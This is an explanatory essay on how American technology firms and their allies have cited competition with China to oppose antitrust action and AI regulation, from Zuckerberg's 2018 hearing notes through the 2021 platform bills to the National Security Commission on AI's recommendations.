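# Technology firms invoking competition with China against regulation and antitrust

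## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

Since 2018, American technology firms and their allies have opposed laws and lawsuits by arguing that they would help China overtake the United States. When Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified before the Senate in April 2018, he brought a prepared answer in case anyone asked about breaking up his company. It read "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies". A photographer photographed the page, and Bloomberg Law reported the answer in *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018).

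In its general form, the China argument is that a particular rule or antitrust action would help China overtake the United States, so the government should drop or weaken it. Antitrust is the law against monopolisation, anticompetitive mergers and collusion; most other countries call it competition law. A breakup, the remedy anticipated in Zuckerberg's notes, is an order or law that splits a company into separately owned firms.

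Speakers have since applied the same reasoning to privacy law and, above all, to artificial intelligence. In *Executive Order 14365* (2025), President Trump declared the country to be "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and wrote that American AI companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He did not name the adversaries. Earlier that year, Senator Ted Cruz had named China, saying that the way to beat it was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri collects many similar remarks in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

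Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and China compete in a technology that matters for security.
2. The firm or industry in question is what keeps the United States ahead.
3. The proposed rule would slow that firm or industry materially.
4. China would not face a similar slowdown.
5. The loss to the United States would outweigh the harm that the rule prevents.

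Therefore, the government should drop or weaken the rule.

Few speakers state all five. Zuckerberg came close in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that the nations leading in advanced AI will shape a new balance of power, and that Meta would help America lead by delivering its models to billions of people. He argued that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could put the lead at risk while foreign models race ahead, and that falling behind overall would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting security problem than "any specific issue we'll face in its development". But he conceded that where American labs are ahead by more than a few months, taking more time over new risks may be safer.

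### Why the conclusion needs all five

If the two countries compete only for customers, in a trade with no bearing on security, a Chinese gain is an ordinary commercial loss, and few people would suspend antitrust law over it. (Whether a social network counts as a security technology was open to question in 2018.) If other American firms would do the same work equally well, slowing one of them does the country little harm. If the industry can comply with a rule by filling in some forms and waiting a few days, there is little to weigh against the rule. If China has delays of its own, from regulation or a shortage of chips, the gap between the countries may not change. And a rule that does set the United States back may still prevent something worse.

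How much delay is "material" depends on the size of the lead. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2023 that fears of regulating America into second place were overblown, partly because Chinese language models relied heavily on American research, according to the summary in CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. A month's delay would matter little with a lead of that kind. In 2026 Zuckerberg assumed a much smaller lead, saying that competitors copy innovations within months, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". The claim that a given rule would slow the country materially could therefore be false in one year and true three years later, even if the rule stayed the same.

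Many people accept that China is a serious rival but reject the rest of the argument. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that treats China as an adversary, advises policymakers in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* to dismiss the firms' "specious" security appeals and judge antitrust reform on its merits. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts from great-power competition and reaches the opposite conclusion from Zuckerberg. He argues that concentration reduces innovation and leaves the government dependent on a few contractors, so breaking up and regulating the big firms would make the country more secure. Both deny that the incumbents are what keeps the United States ahead (premise 2).

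*Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 post on the dangers of advanced AI in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, grants that China has large ambitions and spends heavily on them. It concludes that the American lead and the risks of AI are both big enough to justify guardrails "even if it stifles innovation". In effect, it accepts for the sake of argument that regulation slows innovation, but rejects the final weighing (premise 5).

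Premise 1 is also more modest than the language that usually surrounds it, because it requires only competition. The race narrative goes further, describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a writer who holds that this narrative began as a fiction and in significant regards remains one, because its promoters are nearly all in the West and the actual race to human-level AI is mainly among American companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. A reader who agrees with them can still accept premise 1 but has less reason to accept premise 5, because delay does the most harm in a contest where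 the winner takes everything.

Abiri divides the reasoning differently, into three assumptions that "must all hold". The first is that a brief period of rapid, unregulated development produces a durable lead, the second that regulation slows development enough to matter, and the third that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment destroys. The second corresponds to premise 3 and the third to premise 5. The first is not a separate premise in the five-premise version, but it affects the weighing, since a lead that rivals erase in a few months is presumably worth less than a permanent one. Abiri reports that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one, on a public ranking, shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

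Zuckerberg and Abiri agree that leads in AI are short, but they disagree about what a country can do with one. Zuckerberg infers that every month is valuable, while Abiri concludes that a month's lead does not justify a permanent loss of oversight. Abiri allows that a year of superiority might justify that loss if it let a country secure its critical infrastructure, set lasting standards or make breakthroughs in defence. A brief lead would also be very valuable if AI systems began to improve themselves so quickly that the first country to reach that point stayed ahead permanently. But Rendall and colleagues fear that people would lose control of the technology in that same scenario, so it increases both the potential benefit and the potential harm at issue in premise 5.

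If a premise is false, the argument no longer counts against a rule, but the rule may still be clumsy or pointless for other reasons. The premises can also be true to different degrees. If a testing requirement would slow small developers badly and large ones hardly at all, the China argument might support exempting small developers but not repealing the requirement.

In political debate, people often skip the middle steps of the argument. Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a security threat so that officials can set ordinary rules and debate aside. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described something similar in 2023, as Mollman reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (2023). Andreessen said that officials in Washington begin by wanting to damage the technology companies. Then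 China comes up, and the same person decides that "we need American technology companies to succeed". Nothing in the account suggests that anyone asked which companies or which rule were at issue, or how much delay the rule would cause.

### Antitrust, liability and safety rules

The argument has three main targets, and it is most exposed at a different point in each.

The case against antitrust action depends almost entirely on premise 2, that the firm keeps the United States ahead. A breakup leaves the engineers, patents and data centres in the country under different owners. Opponents must therefore show that the American lead comes from common ownership and the scale it brings. This is the usual case for a national champion, a large domestic firm that the state protects or favours because it competes with foreign rivals. CSIS's *What Does It Really Mean to Talk about Tech Competition?*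 presents the contrary view that a crowded market drives innovation and avoids single sources of failure. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, added premise 4 in 2019 when she warned that China was not going to break up its own large companies. The Chinese government later intervened against its technology giants, and Brookings' *The Chinese government embraces tech industry competition* treats her point as no longer valid for that reason.

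Liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm that its products or conduct cause. It does not in itself forbid or postpone anything, so the argument against it depends mainly on the claim of a material slowdown (premise 3). Any delay comes from how firms and their insurers respond to the risk of having to pay. Lawyers review the launch, insurers raise their prices, and managers hold back a feature they cannot vouch for. These effects vary in strength, and Navigating AI Risks gives an example from American credit cards in which liability led to innovation. Card companies in the early 1970s made customers bear the cost of fraud. After Congress limited customers' liability in 1974, the payment networks had to absorb more of the losses, and they later developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, to detect unusual spending. The case shows that a duty to pay can redirect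 innovation as well as discourage it, but it proves little about AI, where a single accident could cost far more than a stolen card. Abiri adds that uncertainty about liability can itself paralyse firms, which is a reason for clear rules more than for having none.

Safety rules require developers to do something before or during release, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting the results or protecting the model from theft. Many apply only to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A mandatory test before release takes time, so some slowdown is easier to concede here than with liability, although its size remains open. The hard part is weighing the benefits of a rule against its harms (premise 5). Antitrust cases weigh lower prices and fairer markets against national security, but with a rule against AI-assisted bioweapons or cyberattacks,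 national security is on both sides. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing could itself bring about what the racers fear, since the United States might lose, the contest might set off a war, or people might lose control of the systems they build. On that view, a rule that slows a country's AI development may also make the country safer.

Premise 4 matters for safety rules too. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation" (quoted in Navigating AI Risks). Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), however, report that China regulated AI and kept innovating. This finding is awkward for both sides because it contradicts the idea that Chinese developers work without rules, but also suggests that those rules did not hold them back much. It does not directly support the idea that American rules would set American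 companies back. The same researchers judge that American companies' far greater capital and computing power give them an advantage "regardless of what regulations emerge".

Much of the fight over liability and safety rules in the United States is over preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. In the 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace conflicting state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fifty different sets of requirements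 may well slow companies down, as Trump wrote, but a strict federal standard would solve that problem just as well as a lax one. Rivalry with China supports the lax standard only if the strict one would also fail the weighing in premise 5.

The people who ask for such rules fall roughly into two camps. The AI ethics camp concentrates on present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, and on the companies' power, while the AI safety camp concentrates on catastrophic risk from advanced systems. Many people belong to both or neither, but the division helps explain why critics of the China argument often don't address each other's objections. Critics who worry mainly about corporate power tend to dispute that the large firms serve the national interest at all. If their main worry is catastrophe, they may accept the rivalry, and even the firms' importance, but object that the possible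 harm far outweighs both.

### Motive and soundness

The firms that use the China argument usually stand to gain from it. Axios' *Tech giants' new defense* (2018) described companies trying to use Washington's concern about China to defuse its concern about their size, and the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) called the industry's case against antitrust cynical. These criticisms concern the speakers' motives, and all five premises could be true even if the criticisms are right. An official with no financial stake can also sincerely believe a false premise.

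Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*, covering the 2018 hearing, separated Zuckerberg's motive from the merits of his argument. It noted that he had spent years courting the government in Beijing and may have raised China to stave off regulation. It also noted that it was not clear that regulating Facebook would speed the rise of Chinese rivals at all. Only the doubt about Chinese rivals counts against the argument. Abiri also believes that the argument persists because it serves powerful interests, but he first tests it on its merits.

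A speaker's motive matters more for premises that depend on the speaker's word. A company knows what a testing requirement would cost it and outsiders often do not, so an unsupported estimate from a company that opposes the requirement deserves some skepticism. So does a smaller rival's assurance to Congress that a breakup would destroy nothing of value, if that rival hopes to pick up customers afterward. Motive matters less for claims about Chinese law, because anyone who reads Chinese can check what the law requires. Technology executives have no more authority than anyone else on whether a month's lead is worth more than the harm a rule would prevent.

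## How did technology firms bring China into the fight over antitrust?

Facebook brought the China argument to Congress at a hearing about privacy. On 10 April 2018, two Senate committees questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had secretly collected information from 87 million Facebook users. Journalists photographed his notes during a recess, and they included a prepared answer on breaking up the company, The Japan Times reported.

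Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, gave Mark Zuckerberg an opening to use the China argument. Sullivan suggested that nobody could have built Facebook in China in ten years, and Zuckerberg answered that there were "some very strong Chinese internet companies". A partial transcript from the Office of Senator Dan Sullivan (2018) records Sullivan telling him that he was supposed to say yes. Sullivan then asked whether Facebook was too powerful. Zuckerberg replied that most of its two billion users lived abroad, which should make Americans proud, and that the Chinese companies were a "real strategic and competitive threat" that technology policy should consider. But when Sullivan asked directly about Congress's instinct to regulate or break up large companies, Zuckerberg talked only about regulation.

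Sullivan worried that Facebook had become so dominant that the next Facebook could not emerge from a dorm room. If he was right, protecting the company might prevent the rise of the firm that would keep the country ahead.

Zuckerberg also applied the argument to privacy law. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked what legislation might prevent another Cambridge Analytica, Zuckerberg said that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as facial recognition, but that American firms still had to be free to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute later cited this as a claim that consent requirements themselves create the risk of falling behind. This slightly overstates his position, since he endorsed special consent and asked for a balance, without identifying any rule that would go too far. China did have three billion-dollar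 companies devoted to facial recognition while the United States had none, but Quartz attributed this largely to the Chinese government, which backed the companies and used their products for public surveillance. Looser consent rules would not have given American firms that kind of government support.

### From prepared notes to a public position

Three months later Zuckerberg made the case openly, in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher for Recode. On antitrust, he said that if the country decided to "clip the wings" of its technology companies, others would take their place, and that the Chinese ones "do not share the values that we have". According to Firstpost, which quoted the remarks at length, he also predicted that Chinese companies would be less willing to help the American government against terrorism or election interference. Most of the criticism that followed the interview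 concerned his reluctance to remove false information, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2018).

In his notes, he described a breakup as damaging an American industry. In the interview, he said it would also damage the character of the internet and the government's ability to get help from the companies that run it. Neither of these added reasons depends on who has the better technology, so a critic could not answer them just by showing that the United States was well ahead.

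The threat to Facebook had grown by May 2019. Chris Hughes, one of its founders, had called for a breakup, and Senator Elizabeth Warren was proposing to split several of the largest technology companies. Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg told CNBC (2019) that a breakup would not fix what worried people, such as election security and privacy, and that Facebook wanted new rules for the internet instead. She then said she had heard in private meetings in Washington, from both parties, that people were also concerned about the power of Chinese technology companies and realised that "those companies are not going to be broken up". Business Insider called this a new scare tactic and expected to hear much more of it.

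Outsiders can't check what the politicians told her in those meetings, but at least one lawmaker said much the same in public. At an event in August 2020, Representative Will Hurd, a Texas Republican who was helping prepare a national AI strategy, said he did not believe breaking up great American companies was the way to out-compete China. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, agreed. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, took Hurd's comment as a sign of what some lawmakers were thinking, and noted that Schmidt chaired a Defense Department advisory board while holding a large stake in Google's parent company.

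Schmidt had made his own case against breakups in The Daily Telegraph, days after Sandberg's interview. Fox News (2019) reported that he was about to leave the board of Google's parent company. He told the newspaper that he saw no "basis in law for a breakup" and that prices would rise. China was a minor part of his case. He complained that "regulatory bias" in Europe and the United States was hurting Western companies to China's benefit. According to the trade publication IBC, his example was payments and financial services, where he thought Chinese companies were exploiting the strictness of Western rules. That complaint is about financial regulation and has little to do with whether one company should own both a search engine and a video site.

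Open Markets Institute's *Why Monopolies Abroad Don't Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019) treated the two interviews as examples of the same talking point, which more and more platform companies were using. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, conceded that the idea had some influence on policymakers, including the French and German finance ministers.

In October 2019 an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment made a more careful version of the companies' argument, saying that the size of technology companies can be an asset to the armed forces. The Pentagon was planning a vast cloud-computing system for use on battlefields and under attack, and had found only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft. The analyst called for a debate weighing the security risks of breaking up the companies against those of leaving them intact. The shortage of bidders can support either side, because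 it shows both how much the Pentagon needs the two companies and how few alternatives it has.

### Facebook's years of courting Beijing

Facebook was poorly placed to make an argument about Chinese values. China has blocked it since 2009 because it would not comply with censorship rules, and Zuckerberg spent much of the following decade trying to get back in. *Facebook whistleblower undercuts Zuckerberg's China defense against breaking up Big Tech* (McGregor and Barrett, 2021) lists his efforts. In 2014 he showed China's internet regulator, Lu Wei, his copy of a book of Xi Jinping's speeches. In 2015 he lectured in Chinese at Tsinghua University, and in 2016 he jogged through the smog in Tiananmen Square. He also reportedly asked Xi to suggest a Chinese name for his unborn daughter, which Facebook denies. The company reportedly spent years building a censored version of its service for mainland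 users but never released it.

Zuckerberg explained his change of tone in a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019. He said Facebook had wanted to enter China, but the censorship rules were incompatible with its values. Because China "never let us in", the company was now freer to speak out. He also warned that six of the ten largest internet platforms were Chinese. Tech Brew (2019) noted that Facebook was doing well enough with 2.7 billion monthly users. It counted David Marcus, who led Facebook's digital-currency project Libra, among the executives who had cited Chinese competition when arguing against regulators. BuzzFeed News observed that Facebook had begun contrasting itself with China only as calls for regulation and antitrust action grew.

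Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, later told a Senate committee under oath that the company had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools. She said that at Beijing's demand it had deleted the account of a Chinese dissident living in the United States. She also alleged that the company had misled Congress about its dealings with the Chinese government, according to Tech Policy Press.

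Her account weakens the claim that the world is safer with Facebook in charge because of the values it would defend, since she describes a company willing to give up those values for access to a market. It does not bear on whether a breakup would help Chinese companies. Zuckerberg nevertheless relied on the claim about values in July 2020, when he appeared before a House antitrust inquiry with the heads of Amazon, Apple and Google. He said that China was exporting its own version of the internet and that "there's no guarantee our values will win out".

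### The bills of 2021

The inquiry led to legislation. In June 2021, members of both parties introduced a package of House bills aimed at the largest platforms, and the House Judiciary Committee approved them. Two related bills followed in the Senate. The main proposals were these:

- The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which had House and Senate versions, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of other businesses that rely on them.
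- The ACCESS Act would have required them to let users move their data to other services, and to make their own services work with competitors'.
- The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have severely restricted their acquisitions of other companies.
- The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have barred them from offering certain products on platforms they own, which in practice would have forced them to sell some businesses.
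- The Open App Markets Act, in the Senate, would have opened Apple's and Google's mobile app stores to competition from other software developers.

Only the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have led to breakups. The other bills in the package would have restricted how the companies behaved or what they bought. An argument that Facebook had developed against breakups therefore had to be expanded to cover those bills.

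The Biden administration rejected the argument while the industry was still adapting it. President Biden wrote in his July 2021 executive order on competition that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but more competition and innovation by firms of every size. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, said the same year that American technology leadership had to be "built on competition, not on concentration". But Laskai and Foster (2024), who quote Sullivan, point out that the country's technological lead now rests heavily on the companies the policy targets. Biden took the opposite view to Zuckerberg, and which of them is right depends on the evidence on breakups and innovation.

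### What the trade group claimed

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, hired the law firm King & Spalding to examine the House bills. The industry's fullest statement of this argument is CCIA's *National Security Issues Posed by House Antitrust Bills*, published in September 2021, which lists six dangers.

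The first argument is that sensitive data and intellectual property would reach foreign adversaries. The House version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have let other businesses "connect to any product or service" of a covered platform, and CCIA objected that neither this bill nor the ACCESS Act had adequate safeguards. It argued that a company beholden to Beijing could demand access to source code or data on American users.

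The second danger CCIA described was to law enforcement. It argued that a large platform sees a wide range of threats and can pass what it learns to the police and intelligence agencies, while several smaller companies would each see less. If customers moved to foreign services, American agencies would also lose the legal power to compel disclosure.

Third, the ban on discrimination might stop platforms from acting against Chinese competitors that spread propaganda, and companies that had been split up would be worse at finding propaganda campaigns. Fourth, the bills might weaken cybersecurity. On this account, a platform that had to allow outside software and share information about threats would find it harder to block malicious apps.

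The fifth danger is unequal treatment. The merger limits would have covered a handful of American companies and no foreign ones. Foreign buyers could then have bid for American start-ups against fewer rivals and at lower prices, and bought any businesses the platforms were forced to sell. The sixth danger is the loss of technological leadership. CCIA called the breadth of American platforms "an important strategic advantage" because larger platforms gather more data and can build better products with it. It also noted that the companies were among the world's biggest spenders on research.

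The warnings about foreign access concern the wording of particular clauses. Congress could have answered them by excluding companies controlled by hostile governments and leaving the rest of each bill intact. The claims about scale apply to any breakup bill, however it is worded, because they assume that size itself protects the country. CCIA presented both kinds of claim together and in cautious language, writing mostly of what the bills "could" or "may" do. It did not estimate how much security the country would lose.

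CCIA's argument about foreign buyers also did not mention that the federal government can already block foreign takeovers on security grounds. In 2018, the government stopped the Singapore-based chipmaker Broadcom from acquiring its American rival Qualcomm, as Quartz noted at the time. A Chinese company hoping to buy a start-up that Google could no longer bid for would have faced the same obstacle. The argument holds better for buyers from friendly countries, but selling a start-up to one of them would do little to help China.

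A month later Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the Senate evidence on the claims about scale. Her team had tracked Chinese operatives who used the platform to watch Uyghurs around the world. She testified that Facebook understaffed its counterespionage work and that state-backed operations were overwhelming the team, McGregor and Barrett reported. Her testimony suggests that a very large company can still spend too little on counterespionage, though it doesn't show that smaller companies would have spent more.

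CCIA asked for intelligence agencies to brief the national security committees before Congress acted on the bills, but it did not ask Congress to reject them on security grounds. In a CCIA press release, its vice president, Arthur Sidney, accused Congress of letting "companies in Russia and China off the hook" and described the bills as industrial policy rather than antitrust.

### The former officials

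Two days after Bloomberg News' *Antitrust Bills Risk National Security, Tech-Funded Study Says* (2021) covered the paper, twelve former security officials made a similar case in a letter to House leaders. They included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director. According to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021), they argued that China was building up national champions, and that restricting American giants while leaving Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba alone could impede innovation "critical to maintaining America's technological edge". Like CCIA, the officials asked Congress to study the security effects before going further. CCIA publicised the letter the same day in *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021), a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog.

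Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence who signed the letter, worked at King & Spalding and had also helped to write CCIA's paper, Competition Policy International reported. Axios noted that several signatories had joined the boards of organisations that received money from technology firms or did work for them. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico reported that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that the large technology companies funded or were otherwise linked to, though the institute's footnote cites a different Politico article, from March 2022. Such ties can range from a salary to a seat on the board of a think tank with a corporate donor, so the count gives little idea of how much money any signatory received.

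Representative David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who led the antitrust subcommittee, told Axios that these were "the same arguments that Facebook and Google have been making" to avoid regulation. He thought the evidence supported the opposite view, and that a lack of competition had caused a decline in innovation that was itself a security threat. In October the American Economic Liberties Project (2021), an antimonopoly group, sent House leaders a reply to the twelve officials, arguing that the officials were asking the government to treat domestic monopolists as state-backed national champions, which would mean copying the Chinese policy they had complained about.

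The officials also left out what Beijing was doing to its own companies. Axios pointed out that, in the week of the letter, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators wanted to break up Alipay, the country's dominant payments app. Sandberg's point about China was out of date by then, but people still made cruder versions of it. Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Donald Trump, told Fox Business in *Former Trump advisers warn Big Tech breakups could make the US vulnerable* that China "has no antitrust laws", although it has had one since 2008.

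Some politicians gave more weight to the companies' conduct abroad than to their defenders' credentials. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, under pressure from the Russian government. Members of both parties said such concessions weakened the national security argument against antitrust action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech cozying up to China and Russia undermines argument* (2021).

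### The campaign of 2022 and the end of the bills

By early 2022, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Open App Markets Act had both won bipartisan support in Senate committee. The Biden administration endorsed the first. The industry responded with a lobbying campaign in which, according to the Heritage Foundation, dozens of former security officials cited competition with China to argue against the bills in open letters, opinion articles and speeches. The American Edge Project, a coalition that Facebook helped to fund, made the same argument to voters.

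Opponents of the legislation also named rivals other than China. In February the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) described the United States as "locked in a race with China and Europe", which counted American allies among the rivals. In April, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another group of former officials released an open letter that focused on Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. They warned that the legislation would "provide an open door for foreign adversaries" to reach American software and hardware. Jeh Johnson, a former homeland security secretary, helped to draft the letter, according to his law firm, Paul, Weiss (2022), and TechNet, an industry association, promoted it. Frances Townsend, a former White House adviser, signed both this letter and the one from September. The security claims about open access could be applied to Russia as well as China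 because they did not depend on a race for technological leadership, whereas the claims about losing the lead were specific to China.

In a third letter that year, former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, former director of national intelligence John Ratcliffe and former White House aide Brian Cavanaugh told congressional leaders that adversaries, "especially China", would welcome any action that weakened the American technology industry. Fang, an investigative journalist, later used tax records to report that the industry had paid one signatory's firm.

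All five bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The House bills had cleared committee in June 2021 but never reached a full House vote, and Senate leaders did not bring either Senate bill to the floor. In December 2022 Congress did pass some smaller antitrust measures. These raised the fees on large mergers and, because of worry about China, made the law slightly stricter by requiring merging companies to disclose subsidies from countries such as China.

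No available evidence shows that the China argument, rather than other lobbying, stopped the bills. Showing that would take something like a record of lawmakers who dropped their support for a bill on security grounds, or an account from the Senate's leaders of why they withheld a vote. The timing gives only weak support to the idea that the China argument was decisive, because the trade group's paper and the twelve officials' letter came out months before the Senate committee votes, and both bills still won bipartisan majorities. The bills also faced other obstacles. In October 2021 AppleInsider attributed the delay in the House partly to the fiscal disputes then occupying Congress. Opponents also warned that the rules would spoil popular free services and make abusive content harder to remove, and the companies spent heavily on lobbying and advertising to spread all these objections.

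The argument may still have helped delay the bills. CCIA and both large groups of former officials asked for a security review, which a hesitant legislator can support more easily than a vote against a popular bill. They only had to show that the question deserved study, not that the bills would harm the country. If Congress is still studying a bill when its two-year term ends, the bill dies without anyone having to vote against it.

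## What did the National Security Commission on AI recommend?

While Eric Schmidt was arguing in the press against breaking up large technology firms, he was leading an official inquiry into AI and American security. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2019. According to *The Final Report*, NSCAI's mandate was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and associated technologies" for national security and defence. That wording pointed the commissioners toward promoting the technology rather than regulating the companies that make it.

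Congress appointed 12 of the commission's 15 members, and President Trump's defence and commerce secretaries chose the other three, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO*. Schmidt was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was his deputy. Four members were executives at large technology companies: Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to take over the company; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; and Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google's cloud division. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a CIA-affiliated venture capital group, and Gilman Louie had run it before him. Five others came from research organisations and universities: Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, William Mark of SRI International, Kenneth Ford of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Jason Matheny of Georgetown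 University, and José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University. Mignon Clyburn and Katharina McFarland were former federal officials. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* pointed out that no member represented a privacy or civil rights group.

The commissioners approved their final report of about 750 pages on 1 March 2021. Northrop (2022) found in *The Bridge Builder* that the report names China more than 600 times, although Congress had not mentioned China when it set up the commission.

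### Money, chips and people

The commissioners' main complaint was that the federal government was spending too little on AI and had no strategy for it. In NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, they wrote that the government was "not organizing or investing to win" against a committed competitor. Most prominently, they proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. It was about $1 billion in 2020. Several of the other figures below come from NSCAI's *Chapter 11* (2021), the detailed plan for the report's innovation chapter. The Pentagon figure comes from Northrop, and the chip figure from Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*.

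| Proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research | $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Pentagon AI research | $8 billion a year |
| National Technology Foundation, a new agency to turn science into working technology | $20 billion a year when fully running |
| Incentives for making chips in the United States | about $35 billion |
| Shared computing for researchers and students | $30 million a year at first |

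The rows overlap because some of the $32 billion would have gone through the new foundation. Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years.

The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. To do this, it recommended paying for factories at home, since a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. It also recommended export controls, which are government limits on sales abroad. The executive summary recommends coordinating with allies to control exports of the machines that make advanced chips. In Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*, Schmidt said the commission focused on hardware because it is much easier to control than algorithms, which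 inevitably spread across borders.

The commissioners also recommended doubling the number of employment-based green cards and giving one to every graduate of an accredited American university with a doctorate in AI, VentureBeat reported. They proposed an academy to train technologists for government and a White House technology council led by the vice president. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

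The commission talked of winning but did not recommend cutting China off. In NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, it proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on emerging technologies and warned that severing research and commercial ties could hurt Americans. It also said it did not want a state-directed economy or a copy of China's fusion of military and civilian industry.

### How far ahead was the United States?

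The commission's best-known claim is that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". The executive summary gives no figure in years for the American lead. In Chapter 9, the commissioners wrote that the leading indexes generally placed the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it. Schmidt and Work called China a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications.

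The estimate of the U.S. lead in years came from Schmidt. A week before the report appeared, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States was one or two years ahead of China, rather than five or ten. Fox Business reported that he later clarified that this was his personal opinion and not necessarily the commission's. Axios nevertheless attributed an estimate of "just a few years' lead" to the report. Schmidt also told Axios that China was five years ahead in e-commerce and electronic payments.

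The commission's warning covers a decade and assumes that trends continue, so it doesn't estimate the effect of a particular delay. A delay of a few months can seem serious when the lead is one or two years.

Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Stanford who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, rejected the warning. He told Northrop that the United States had "an enduring lead", that China was not poised to overtake it, and that there was an incentive to exaggerate China's abilities. Schmidt later cited some evidence for Ding's view in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022). The Global AI Index ranked the United States first overall and gave it a talent score five times China's. Schmidt still thought that China could move ahead within a decade. The index cannot settle the disagreement because it measures talent, research and investment in a single year, and the two men disagree about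 where the countries are heading.

In Chapter 11, the commissioners listed the "current trends" that worried them, including professors and graduate students leaving universities for industry, a shortage of trained people, and technical and ethical standards that were "lagging behind the technology". These trends had little to do with regulation. The last suggests that the commissioners saw a lack of standards as a weakness in the competition.

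### Did the commission use China to resist regulation?

Much of what the National Security Commission on AI wrote about market concentration would have suited the technology companies' opponents. Critics have nonetheless often accused it of using competition with China to argue against regulation and antitrust enforcement. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the watchdog Tech Inquiry, told Fox Business that technology executives on such bodies also act for their companies, and that "they don't want significant regulation or antitrust enforcement".

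NSCAI wrote in Chapter 11 that "competition is critical to a vibrant national security innovation base." The commissioners reasoned that if a strategic industry lacks competition, one bad decision by an incumbent can endanger the country's technological leadership. Their example was Intel, whose delays with a new generation of chips had put American leadership in advanced semiconductors at risk. They wanted start-ups to be able to displace established firms and worried about "mounting barriers to entry", such as the cost of computing power and data. They also observed that well-equipped firms had shifted AI research toward narrow applications.

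According to VentureBeat, the report's position was that consolidation of the AI industry threatens American competitiveness, partly by stifling competition and worsening the loss of academics to industry. This is close to the reverse of premise 2, the claim that the incumbents keep the country ahead. The commissioners showed the danger of depending on a national champion with the example of Intel, the closest the United States had to one in chipmaking.

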